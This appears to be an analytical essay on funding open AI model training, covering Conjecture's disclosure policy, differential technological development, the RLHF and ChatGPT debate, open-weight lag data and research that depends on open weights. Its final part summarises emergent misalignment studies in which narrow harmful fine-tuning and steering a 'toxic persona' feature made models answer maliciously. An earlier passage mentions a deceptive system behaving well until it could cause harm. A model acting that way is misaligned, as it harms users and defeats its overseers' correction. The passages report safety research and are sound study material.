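Conjecture presumes five kinds of disclosure to be hazardous. Three are new code, techniques or theories that make training faster. The other two are revealing to outsiders that Conjecture uses a published method to train networks faster, or that it is interested in one, because this draws attention to ideas that work. By that standard, a fully open release is about as hazardous as a publication can be, since its code and logs show which methods the developers chose and how well they worked. The release would still be presumed hazardous even if, as EleutherAI argues, it contained nothing new.

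Conjecture itself listed drawbacks of secrecy. Researchers who can't talk to one another duplicate work and lose useful criticism, and Conjecture estimated in its policy that 99% of ideas are valuable only as stimulus for other people. One reader objected that the policy sets out a procedure but mostly leaves the people in charge to judge what is hazardous. Their judgement may be poor. Bostrom allowed that an exceptionally altruistic and safety-minded group might do better to keep less conscientious outsiders away, but warned that most groups will think they fit that description.

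### What Leahy has said since

Leahy said in 2022 that he still stood by EleutherAI's case for releasing particular models, and that EleutherAI had never held that everything should be public. He did not present Conjecture's secrecy as a change of mind about EleutherAI. Conjecture would keep its models private by default and might release some case by case.

He was less certain about individual decisions. He told an interviewer that "it may have been a mistake to release GPT-J," though he didn't think it was. He cited interpretability papers that used the model, and Redwood Research's use of the GPT-Neo models, as reasons to think the releases had helped. In a comment written after he stopped leading EleutherAI, he repeated that Conjecture was "not a deep shift" in his beliefs about open source.

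Leahy ran Conjecture until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, an advocacy group that wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence. In Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, he proposes criminalising attempts to build superintelligence and regulating steps towards it, such as AI systems that build other AI systems without human input. He says these restrictions should not apply to all AI. He compares the present situation to driving in thick fog towards a cliff, where the only safe choices are to stop or to go extremely slowly.

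Leahy does not discuss EleutherAI's releases or open weights in that interview, nor does he withdraw his earlier defence. The two positions are compatible, because a model like GPT-J was nowhere near superintelligence. But EleutherAI's policy relied on its members being able to tell which models were safe to release, and Leahy now argues that nobody knows where the dangerous level of ability begins, so both views become harder to hold as a developer gets closer to the frontier.

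## The view that each project should be judged by its differential effect

A third view is that funders should judge each project by its differential effect, meaning how much it advances safety compared with how much it advances capabilities. People who hold this view think both sides are classifying the wrong thing. EleutherAI trained GPT-J, a general-purpose model, and also trained models on filtered text to test a safeguard. Anyone who labels the whole group, or asks only whether it publishes its weights, has to judge both projects the same way. Black and colleagues defended GPT-NeoX-20B by the differential-effect standard, and many critics of open training accept it too, so the two sides disagree mainly about how to apply it.

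### Choosing which technology comes first

The standard comes from Bostrom's work on existential risk. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued that a technology's effects depend partly on when it arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances, and that funders can influence all of these. He therefore proposed the principle of differential technological development, which is to attend to how fast technologies are developed relative to one another. A funder who can't prevent a dangerous technology may still be able to get a defence ready first. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes a forerunner of the idea in ancient China, where followers of the philosopher Mo Zi spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make attacking other states impractical.

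*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) recast the idea as a principle for governments and other institutions. Most earlier efforts at responsible innovation had tried to shape one technology at a time. The paper proposed considering many technologies together, because some reduce the risks of others or can replace them at lower risk. It modelled this approach on the way governments have favoured low-emission technologies.

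But energy is an easier case than AI. Improving a wind turbine doesn't also improve coal plants, whereas making a language model more honest may also make it more useful.

### What an X-risk analysis asks of a project

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) applied the principle to individual research projects in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). They start from the point that general capability, such as accuracy on typical tasks or skill at reasoning, can make an AI system either safer or more dangerous. A more intelligent model avoids some mistakes, but it can do more damage if it has bad goals or someone misuses it.

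One method might raise a model's score on a safety test without changing its general abilities, while another might do so only by making the model better at everything. Hendrycks and Mazeika regard the first as a clear gain in safety. They call the extra ability from the second a capabilities externality, and they think its overall effect on safety is uncertain. Ordinary progress in AI would have brought the second method's improvement anyway, and they think safety research should improve safety by more than that.

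This warning applies to pretraining, which Hendrycks and Mazeika list among the capabilities techniques that also improve results on some safety goals, such as withstanding unusual inputs. If a group trained a better general model and it also did better on those goals, that would not show that the group had advanced safety more than capabilities.

Hendrycks and Mazeika give two examples of safety goals that can turn into capabilities work. One is training a model to satisfy users' preferences, which will probably make it more capable because users prefer smarter models. The other is truthfulness, which depends partly on accuracy, a general ability. Truthfulness also includes honesty and calibration, where a calibrated model's confidence matches how often it is right. They advise safety researchers to work on honesty and calibration and leave accuracy to others.

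They ask researchers to measure how far a method improves a stated safety goal and how far it improves results on ordinary tests of ability. Researchers can then see whether they have improved the balance between the two, and more cautious ones can aim for almost no gain in general ability. They give the example of anomaly detection, in which a model recognises that an input is unlike those it learned from. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at this, but some methods improve it without a substantial gain in accuracy.

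EleutherAI's filtering study suits this procedure well, because the researchers could measure what a model knew about biological weapons separately from how well it did everything else. GPT-J is harder to assess this way, because its main claimed benefit was the research that other people would do with it, which neither measurement would capture. Hendrycks and Mazeika call it simplistic to demand that every project reduce risk directly, and they count indirect benefits such as better monitoring tools and cheaper safety features. A model release could qualify on those grounds, but a funder would have to find out who had used the model and for what.

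Hendrycks and Mazeika also reject the argument that safety researchers must advance capabilities to have something worth studying. They say that many useful safety problems don't require advancing capabilities, and that capabilities research is hardly neglected, so safety researchers can let others build better models and study those later. This would have been a poor answer to EleutherAI in 2021, when outsiders had no comparable model to study, but it is a better one now that they have such models.

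### Christiano's defence of work on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training a model on people's ratings of its answers. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends his work on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. This is the most detailed defence of a project that advanced both safety and capabilities, because he goes through the possible harms and roughly estimates how much the work accelerated capabilities.

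Christiano thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was for people to judge its actions and for developers to train it towards the actions they judged best. He expected simple versions of this to run into problems, because people can't easily evaluate the consequences of complicated actions, and a deceptive system might behave well until it could do damage too quickly for anyone to correct. His ideas for dealing with these problems, such as having AI systems help the human judges, also required a model to learn from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that was impractical. He worked on the basic method so that he and others could later improve it.

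He gives several reasons for building the simple version first:

- Few people will work on the ways RLHF might fail until someone has built it and seen it fail.
- Researchers can learn more about those failures from a working system than from argument alone.
- More ambitious proposals use the same technical ingredients.
- Alignment researchers who avoid anything that makes AI useful will lack the engineering skill to put their own ideas into practice.

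The main argument against RLHF research is that it made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous AI closer. Christiano replied that developers could have got nearly the same results in other ways, such as training models to imitate good answers, and that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He thought safety research generally contributes little to capabilities because few people do it and they aren't trying to speed AI up. He also thought it unwise to delay AI by leaving it bad at doing what people want, which he compared to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones.

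His most disputed argument concerns what AI researchers call an overhang, unused potential that someone could later exploit all at once. He argued that without RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer and then invested more abruptly when they noticed the models' potential. In his view, this would have slowed progress at first but sped it up later, at a more dangerous time.

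Christiano did not treat all work on RLHF as alignment research. He wrote that researchers should justify each project by arguing that it helps address important failures. He favoured work on cases where human judges can't easily tell whether an answer is right. He also conceded that if his whole approach to alignment were unworkable, most of the benefits he claimed would disappear.

### The dispute over ChatGPT

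OpenAI had released ChatGPT, which it trained with RLHF, two months before Christiano's post. Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum where the post appeared, objected in the comments that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT's success was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

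Christiano thought a chatbot trained on examples of good dialogue would have had much the same effect. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because few people had noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. Once the two agreed that Habryka meant total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, Christiano accepted that an increase of 2–5% was plausible. He estimated that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated closer to 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the new money would go more directly into building human-level AI. He also worried that ChatGPT would bring more companies into the race.

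Those estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. If Habryka was right that RLHF accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's impact, RLHF's share was four weeks or more. In a footnote he added much later, Christiano guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

Some evidence favours Habryka. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically when it appeared in early 2023, and commenters believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka concluded that RLHF had made the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. Another commenter blamed poor training, since some earlier models trained without RLHF had not repeated themselves constantly as Sydney did. OpenAI had also reported that its raters preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion weights trained with RLHF to those from a version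 of GPT-3 more than 100 times as large. That comparison may overstate the benefit of RLHF, because OpenAI had trained the smaller model to give answers its raters would like.

Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF made no difference if other people would have developed it anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that most research makes a difference by making something happen sooner, and that a harmful effect has to be weighed against the benefits. He is right, but if others would soon have developed RLHF, his work brought forward both the harm and the benefits to alignment by only a short time. A defender who discounts the harm for this reason has to discount the benefits too.

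Christiano and Habryka both estimated how much ChatGPT had sped up AI, but neither estimated how much RLHF had advanced alignment. Judging RLHF by its differential effect requires both estimates.

In this exchange, Christiano said he thought the big argument that safety-minded people had done harm concerned their part in training language models, not RLHF. This is his most important remark for open training groups, because it means his defence of RLHF does not extend to training models in general. A group that trains models would need its own argument about which failures the work helps to address.

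### Work aimed at a goal and work that helps by accident

Lawrence Chan, one of the LTFF managers in the 2023 discussion, guessed that targeted research is about ten times as effective as incidental research. He said he wasn't sure of the exact multiple, and he left out foundational research.

Applied to model training, the guess implies that for every unit of progress a team makes on the goal it aims at, it adds 0.1 units to the other. A safety team then makes ten times as much progress on safety as on capabilities. A team that only wants the best general model it can afford makes ten times as much progress on capabilities as on safety, even if some of its members hope to help with safety. A team that split its effort equally would advance both equally. To advance safety three times as much as capabilities, it would have to spend about four-fifths of its effort on safety.

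The result looks different in percentages because the two fields are such different sizes. If there are 100 capabilities teams for each safety team, roughly the ratio Hobbhahn and Räuker estimated for papers, the 101 teams together produce 100.1 units of capabilities progress and 11 units of safety progress. The table shows what one more team would add.

| Aim of the extra team | Safety progress | Capabilities progress | Speedup of safety | Speedup of capabilities |
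|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 unit | 0.1 units | about 9% | 0.1% |
| A better general model | 0.1 units | 1 unit | 0.9% | 1% |

On these assumptions, a team that trains general models speeds up both fields by nearly the same percentage. That is better than the tenfold guess suggests at first, but it still wouldn't help alignment catch up with capabilities.

The calculation also gives a reason not to rely heavily on the guess. Ten of the 11 units of safety progress come from capabilities teams that weren't trying to produce any, which few safety funders would believe. The guess is also hard to apply to a published model because, like foundational research, a model is useful mainly through what other people do with it, and some of those people aim directly at safety. The guess is more useful for comparing what two teams are trying to do than for calculating the value of a release.

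### Effects that nobody foresaw

A funder has to judge a project before its effects are known, and even the people doing the work can be badly wrong about them. Christiano developed RLHF partly to prepare for more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. He later said that these methods needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected before they started working. The argument he found most compelling against the value of his work was that alignment researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else.

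Another LTFF manager doubted that anyone trying to improve the long-term future could be more than about 60% or 70% confident that a given action would do more good than harm. The manager argued that mistakes might not average out over many grants, because one exceptionally bad grant could outweigh all the good ones, and grants that rest on the same assumptions can fail together. If a funder is wrong about whether open models help alignment more than capabilities, for example, it will probably be wrong about every open training grant it makes.

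### Researchers as judges of their own work

The main recent criticism of the standard is about the people who apply it. Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, draws on his time at DeepMind and OpenAI to argue that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI capabilities. The future could go in many ways, so researchers can nearly always imagine a future in which their favoured project helps. Money, prestige and the wish to matter all encourage them to choose that future.

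One of his examples is WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the internet. John Schulman, who led the project at OpenAI, argued that it would help with alignment because, as Ngo remembers it, models that could look things up would be more honest. This persuaded several researchers who cared about alignment to join, and WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Hendrycks and Mazeika's distinction would have helped here, since looking things up makes a model more accurate but not necessarily more honest.

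Ngo is particularly suspicious of arguments about overhangs. He observes that safety researchers have used them to defend faster progress in algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that a shortage of something else would limit the danger later. If people find a reason to speed up every ingredient, nothing is left to limit the danger. He compares claims about differential effect to an investor's claim to know when to leave a stock market bubble. The investor's success depends on what everyone else does, and the investment itself makes the bubble bigger.

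In reply, the head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which works on supervising AI systems whose output people can't easily check, agreed that he should change course if earlier researchers who followed the same policy had made things worse. But he thought Ngo had assumed that the benefits of their work were close to zero. He pointed out that current AI systems could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, and that people can read much of their reasoning. Ngo thought most of what had gone better than expected was luck. He also said he couldn't reliably judge what would have happened otherwise, so he doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad overall.

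Ngo's history is good evidence that researchers shouldn't be the only judges of their own work. It doesn't establish that differential effects are meaningless, and the reply from Anthropic shows that his broader criticism still depends on estimating them. Ngo suggests that researchers choose as if many others will copy them, state in advance which beliefs their decision depends on, and admit publicly if those beliefs prove false. A funder could ask applicants for such a statement and have someone outside the project assess it.

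Funders who see only what a group publishes can't reward it for withholding research, so even an impartial judge would miss some of the best decisions. A commenter from the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague wrote that in early 2023 its members had discussed ways to make language models more capable and had chosen not to publish them. The group got almost no credit for this and had trouble raising money and keeping staff.

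### When the ratio misleads

A project's ratio of safety to capabilities gains also doesn't show how large those gains are. Suppose one project adds 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities, and another adds 100 of safety and 50 of capabilities. The first has the better ratio. But if a unit of capabilities does as much harm as a unit of safety does good, the second project has a net value of 50 units and the first has 9. If a unit of capabilities does twice as much harm, the second has a net value of zero and the first has 8. A funder therefore needs to know how large both effects are and how harmful faster progress is. This matters for work like RLHF, which may have had large effects on both safety and capabilities.

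Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to aim for almost no capabilities gain avoids most of this problem, but it would also rule out much work that makes AI both safer and more useful. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* takes nearly the opposite position, treating the added capability as an advantage because companies are more likely to adopt safety methods that help them compete. A commenter on a related essay, *The case for a negative alignment tax*, pointed out that the main worry remains, because safe transformative AI could still be harder to build than the dangerous kind even if alignment work makes today's AI more useful.

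Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that people who make these comparisons often misunderstand safety. He thinks the fundamental danger is the power that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would confer, whether or not people kept control of it. Alignment research reduces the risk of losing control, but it also makes AI systems more acceptable to customers and governments, which brings that power closer. RLHF is his main example. He still supports differential technological development, but would direct it towards better governance and defences against dangerous technologies.

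Nielsen proposes asking whether a project makes AI companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society, especially for governance and defence. Open training groups do well on part of this test because they give people outside the companies the means to study AI. But he also worries that people will adapt published techniques and models for harmful purposes, so he would have reason to support a group's research on safeguards but oppose the release of a powerful model.

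## Whether open releases speed up frontier developers

Critics and supporters of open training disagree about how much it speeds up frontier developers, the companies training the most capable models. An open release could speed those companies up by giving them data, software or methods for their own models. It could also make them hurry for fear of losing customers or prestige to an open competitor.

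Several companies have reported in their papers that they used EleutherAI's work, but that doesn't prove it saved them time. The size of the speedup depends on what a company would have used instead, and how soon. If it would have had an equally good dataset two weeks later, the release saved it two weeks at most, and no time if it was waiting for chips anyway.

### Data from the Pile

EleutherAI's training dataset combined 22 sources, including web pages, books, code and scientific papers. *The Pile* (2021) reported that models the size of GPT-2 did better in many domains when trained on the dataset than when trained on web text alone.

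Microsoft and Nvidia made the heaviest use of the Pile, EleutherAI's open dataset. They trained a model with 530 billion weights, three times as many as GPT-3, on 15 datasets. Eleven of these came from the Pile and supplied about 61% of the training text, according to *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022). The developers prepared two others, both large collections of web pages, by a procedure similar to EleutherAI's.

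Anthropic used less of the Pile. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes models of up to 52 billion parameters that the company trained in its first year. Web pages and internet books made up 87% of the ordinary text in their training data. Most of the smaller sources, such as patents and film scripts, came from the Pile, so the Pile probably supplied no more than about 13% of that text.

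Meta trained its LLaMA models partly on Books3, which is one part of the Pile. *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* (2023) reports that Books3 contains about 200,000 books from pirate sources and that BloombergGPT was also trained on it. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports that Books3 and a collection of out-of-copyright books together made up 4.5% of Meta's training mix.

The companies that were ahead at the time didn't need the Pile. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 before the Pile existed, and *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) notes that the Pile's mix of sources resembles what OpenAI, Google and DeepMind reported using for their models. Touvron and colleagues suggested that LLaMA did worse than its closed rivals on a broad exam-style test because it was trained on only 177 gigabytes of books and papers, while the rivals had used up to 2 terabytes of books.

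A newcomer such as Anthropic in 2021 had more to gain from the Pile. But EleutherAI's volunteers built it in about six months with almost no money, so a funded company could probably have built the parts it wanted in less time. Books3 may be an exception, since a company's lawyers might have stopped it from collecting pirated books itself.

### Training and testing software

GPT-NeoX is EleutherAI's library for splitting the training of a large model across many processors. Black and colleagues built it on Megatron and DeepSpeed, which Nvidia and Microsoft had already published. Those two companies used the same tools to train their 530-billion-parameter model, so in this case the non-profit borrowed from the companies. Anthropic and Meta both described training systems that their own engineers had built.

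The library is more useful to organisations without such engineers. Biderman told the Senate forum that EleutherAI had taught staff at Oak Ridge National Laboratory about language models and helped make it possible to train them on the laboratory's supercomputers. This help supports the critics' claim that open groups increase the number of organisations able to train large models, but it is poor evidence that they speed up the leading developers.

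Large companies have made more use of EleutherAI's evaluation harness, a program that runs the same tests on different models and scores them the same way. Microsoft and Nvidia based their evaluation on it. For most multiple-choice tests, Touvron and colleagues followed its method of choosing the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, after adjusting for the answer's length in characters. EleutherAI says the harness has become the standard tool for evaluating open models.

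For some tests, both teams used a scoring formula from the GPT-3 paper instead of the harness's, so they could have managed without the harness. A competent team could probably write a replacement in weeks. The agreement among developers to test models in the same way would be harder to replace. As Biderman pointed out, the same model sometimes gets different scores on the same test in different papers. Consistent scores help a company choose between training recipes, but safety researchers need them just as much.

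### Methods

Methods are a harder case for EleutherAI's defenders, because a good one can be useful at any scale. One example is rotary position embeddings, which give a transformer the information it needs about word order. They rotate pairs of numbers inside the model through an angle that depends on the word's position, so the result of comparing two words depends on how far apart they are.

Other researchers invented the technique in 2021. EleutherAI adopted it early and showed publicly that it worked on large models. Touvron and colleagues named EleutherAI's GPT-Neo models as their inspiration for using it in LLaMA. Publishing such a result can save a company an experiment, and Conjecture's policy presumes that this kind of disclosure is hazardous.

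In a second example, a volunteer project's design reached a frontier model more directly. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which combines information from different words, and a feedforward part, which processes each word separately. Normally the second part waits for the first. Google says in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* that it redesigned the layers so that both parts could run at once. This helped it use 57.8% of its chips' theoretical computing power, a record for models of that size. The volunteer project's model, GPT-J, had used the same arrangement the year before, and Google's technical paper on PaLM cites GPT-J. GPT-J had 6 billion weights and PaLM had 540 billion, so the design was useful in a model 90 times as large.

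Google's use of this arrangement in PaLM is the best evidence for the critics among EleutherAI's early releases. Google's engineers might have found it themselves, but nobody outside the company can say when. The arrangement made PaLM cheaper to train, but Google could have trained the model without it.

Another method, YaRN (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023), lets a model handle documents much longer than those it was trained on. YaRN starts from the fact that rotary embeddings use many rotation speeds at once. The fast rotations help the model distinguish nearby words. The slowest don't complete a single turn within the longest training text, so a longer text produces angles that never occurred in training.

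An earlier method slowed every rotation by the same factor, which blurred the distinction between neighbouring words. YaRN treats the rotations differently according to how many turns each completes within the original maximum length. For Meta's Llama models, it works as follows:

- **Fewer than 1 turn:** YaRN slows the rotation by the full factor, which is 32 if the new maximum length is 32 times the old one.
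- **More than 32 turns:** it leaves the rotation alone.
- **In between:** it blends the two treatments, with less slowing for faster rotations.

YaRN also makes the model's attention slightly more selective to suit the longer text. Peng and colleagues used it to extend the context windows of two Llama 2 models from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens with 600 steps of extra training. They report that YaRN needs a tenth as many tokens and 40% as many training steps as earlier methods.

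Large developers took up this line of work quickly. When the YaRN paper appeared, Meta's Code Llama and Alibaba's Qwen 7B were already using related methods that it built on. DeepSeek later used YaRN itself to extend its V3 model to 128,000 tokens, and OpenAI used it in gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. At least one frontier developer has therefore used a method that an EleutherAI researcher helped develop, although only one of the paper's four authors worked at EleutherAI and two worked at Nous Research.

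How much time this saved is unclear, because several people were working on the same problem in 2023. Two of them independently proposed the earlier method at about the same time, and one of YaRN's forerunners first appeared in a Reddit post. A developer without YaRN would have used one of the alternatives and needed more training for the extension. Peng and colleagues needed less than about 0.1% as much data as the original pretraining, so a method that needed ten times as much would still have used only about 1%.

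Biderman made a much larger claim for open research when she told the Senate forum that open-source researchers had always been AI's "core innovation engine" and that the key components of every large language model came from people who published their work. If she is right, the critics have a stronger case than this evidence suggests, and a defender of open training can't consistently tell legislators that such work drives the field and safety funders that it barely affects it. But her claim covers everyone who publishes, including Google, which developed the transformer, so it is weak evidence of how much a small non-profit adds.

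### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap as the time between the release of an open model's weights and the earlier date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. The scores came from an index designed to compare models over time.

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
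| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 days |

The lag grows until the next open release. By 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true lag longer.

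Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses a different index. As of May, it reported an average lag of four months for the best open models since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about three months for October 2025, so the gap had not been closing steadily. The gap also varies by task: it was about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, and it is longer than the overall average on cyber abilities.

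These figures describe the strongest open models, which come from large companies. Models from non-profits are further behind. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (late 2025) judged that no American open model, including those from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, was as good as the top Chinese ones.

If open models lag the frontier at all, a frontier developer gains little from their weights, because it already has a better model. Much of what the weights contain may also have come from frontier models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude.

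Data, software and methods can still help a developer that has a better model. Touvron and colleagues wrote that EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B was not competitive with the leading closed models, but in the same paper they reported using EleutherAI's data, scoring method and choice of position embeddings. The argument that a group is too far behind to matter therefore applies only to its model weights. Even a lagging model can create competitive pressure, since a customer may prefer a model that is three months out of date if it costs much less.

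### Competitive pressure since DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model. R1 was also a reasoning model. DeepSeek's app briefly became the most popular in Apple's US store, and the chipmaker Nvidia's shares fell by almost a fifth. Understanding AI credits R1 with setting off a wave of open-weight releases by other Chinese companies.

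Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that month by saying the company would bring forward some of its releases. This is direct evidence that an open model changed a frontier developer's schedule. But a company can do this by publishing a finished model sooner, which gives customers earlier access without speeding up the next model. It would matter more for AI risk if OpenAI had also shortened its safety testing or started its next training run early, and Altman's remark doesn't establish either.

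The reaction to Kimi K3 in July 2026 was similar. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) described some American companies as "scrambling to fight back", giving the example of Thinking Machines, a start-up that had just released its own open-weight model. That release was a response to competition among open models, and it is little evidence of how fast the leading closed companies were moving. Jack Clark of Anthropic was fairly calm about K3, writing in *Import AI 465* (2026) that it typically matched or trailed the best American models and was somewhat brittle.

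Competition from open models could slow frontier developers by reducing their profits. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the Arena ranking of AI models, thought K3 might make investors reconsider their assumptions if businesses switched to free Chinese models, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Companies that expect lower profits may find it harder to raise money for larger training runs.

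Open models have taken a larger share of usage than of spending on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to hundreds of models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that eight of the ten most used models there had open weights in August 2026. Yet closed providers took 96% of the spending on models there between May and September 2025. Spending may have shifted since then, but the 2025 figure suggests that R1 did not quickly take paying customers from closed models. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, explains that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, and people pay for those while open models catch up on the rest.

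Open models probably add to the pressure on frontier developers, but they didn't create it, because those developers also compete with one another. In July 2026, Interconnects ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second, and Moonshot, which releases open models, third. Without Moonshot, Anthropic and OpenAI, both closed developers, would still have been competing closely with each other.

Open releases may matter more through their effect on politics. NDTV reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, cited the Chinese releases as a reason not to slow American development with excessive regulation. Mowshowitz complains that people use each such release to argue against AI regulation and safety precautions in general. If these arguments prevented a slowdown, their effect on the frontier could be much larger than that of any dataset. Nobody has shown that they did, and opponents of regulation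 have other arguments.

### Small non-profits and large companies

The evidence of reuse mostly concerns EleutherAI, whereas the evidence of competitive pressure concerns DeepSeek and Moonshot, so a funder can't combine them into a single case against "open AI". Altman changed OpenAI's schedule because of a company's model, not a non-profit's, and a safety funder's decision about whether to support EleutherAI doesn't affect whether Moonshot publishes its weights. Likewise, evidence that EleutherAI's dataset, the Pile, saved leading developers little time doesn't show that a Chinese company's releases are harmless.

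Some companies that publish competitive open models also use non-profits' work. Meta trained LLaMA partly on books from the Pile, and DeepSeek used YaRN to lengthen its model's context. A non-profit could therefore add to the competitive pressure on frontier developers by helping a stronger open developer. But the non-profits' share of that pressure is probably small, because books made up only a small part of LLaMA's training text and DeepSeek had other ways to lengthen the context.

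### Findings that would change the estimate

On the present evidence, small non-profits have saved frontier developers some money and a little time. Most of what they published replicated a company's work or had a close substitute. That could change if a non-profit discovered a much better way to train models. One candidate is Olmo Hybrid, which Ai2 reports matched earlier models with about half the data in some cases. If a frontier developer adopted the design and reported a similar data saving on its own largest model, the effect would be far greater than that of YaRN, and supporters of open training should then accept that small non-profits can speed up frontier developers.

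Companies' internal records could settle more of the dispute than published papers can. If they showed that Google had tested parallel layers before GPT-J appeared, the critics would lose their best early example. If they showed that nobody at Google had considered the idea, and that using it let Google start its next model months sooner, the critics would be right about at least one release.

The most useful evidence on competitive pressure would compare what developers had planned before R1 or Kimi K3 with what they did afterwards. Larger chip orders, earlier training runs or shorter safety tests would support the critics if company records linked them to the open release rather than to a closed rival. If only the release dates changed, the effect on the frontier was small. If an open-weight model took the lead, frontier developers could learn from its weights, and the lag would no longer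 limit what they gained.

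## How much alignment research depends on openly trained models

Much alignment research needs a model's weights, which researchers now get mostly from companies. Some experiments also need the training data or checkpoints. Companies seldom publish these even when they release the weights, so non-profits are harder to replace for such experiments.

### Queries, weights and training data

Some research doesn't require access to a model's weights, because researchers only need to send the model prompts and read its answers. For example, one team had GPT-4 grade and comment on other models' answers, and collected more than a million ratings and comments. Developers can use these in place of people's ratings in RLHF.

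*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) includes 137 papers that used closed models. In almost all of them, researchers only prompted the models. In the eight exceptions, which Miller and colleagues had to search for separately, researchers fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface. That interface accepts at most 512 megabytes of training examples and doesn't let researchers see what changes inside the model.

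The same team found 258 papers whose experiments required weights. About 67% of them fine-tuned a model, 27% examined its internals and 27% compressed it to run more efficiently. Most of the fine-tuning papers introduced new data, typically to improve a model's knowledge or performance in a field such as mathematics or chemistry. Open weights therefore seem to serve more capabilities papers than alignment papers, as the critics would expect. But the sample can't show what share of alignment research needs weights, because the team selected only papers that needed them, from every kind of AI research.

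*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) reports a larger count, covering 157,446 scientific papers that used language models between January 2023 and June 2026. In the first half of 2026, 44% of the papers that used one family of models used an open-weight model, as did 87% of those that used several families, usually to compare them. This count doesn't report safety papers separately either. Alignment research probably depends on weights more than science as a whole does, because interpretability, the largest area of safety research at the main machine learning conferences, usually needs them.

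### Emergent misalignment in open-weight models

Research on emergent misalignment illustrates what access to model weights makes possible. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model started giving malicious answers to ordinary questions. GPT-4o is a closed model, so the discovery didn't depend on open weights.

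OpenAI then studied the effect in its own models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which people can interpret. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", became more active in the misaligned models. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and suppressing it in the misaligned versions made them behave better.

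Researchers outside the company needed open weights to do the same. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used four models from Meta, Alibaba and Google with 7 to 27 billion weights. They fine-tuned copies of each on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and other copies on good advice in the same fields. They asked every copy eight open-ended questions 30 times each and had another model grade the answers. The copies trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% for those trained on good advice.

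Vetter and colleagues also found features that controlled the behaviour. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved copy of Google's Gemma 3 made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Adjusting features in misaligned models lowered the rate to about 1% in the best cases.

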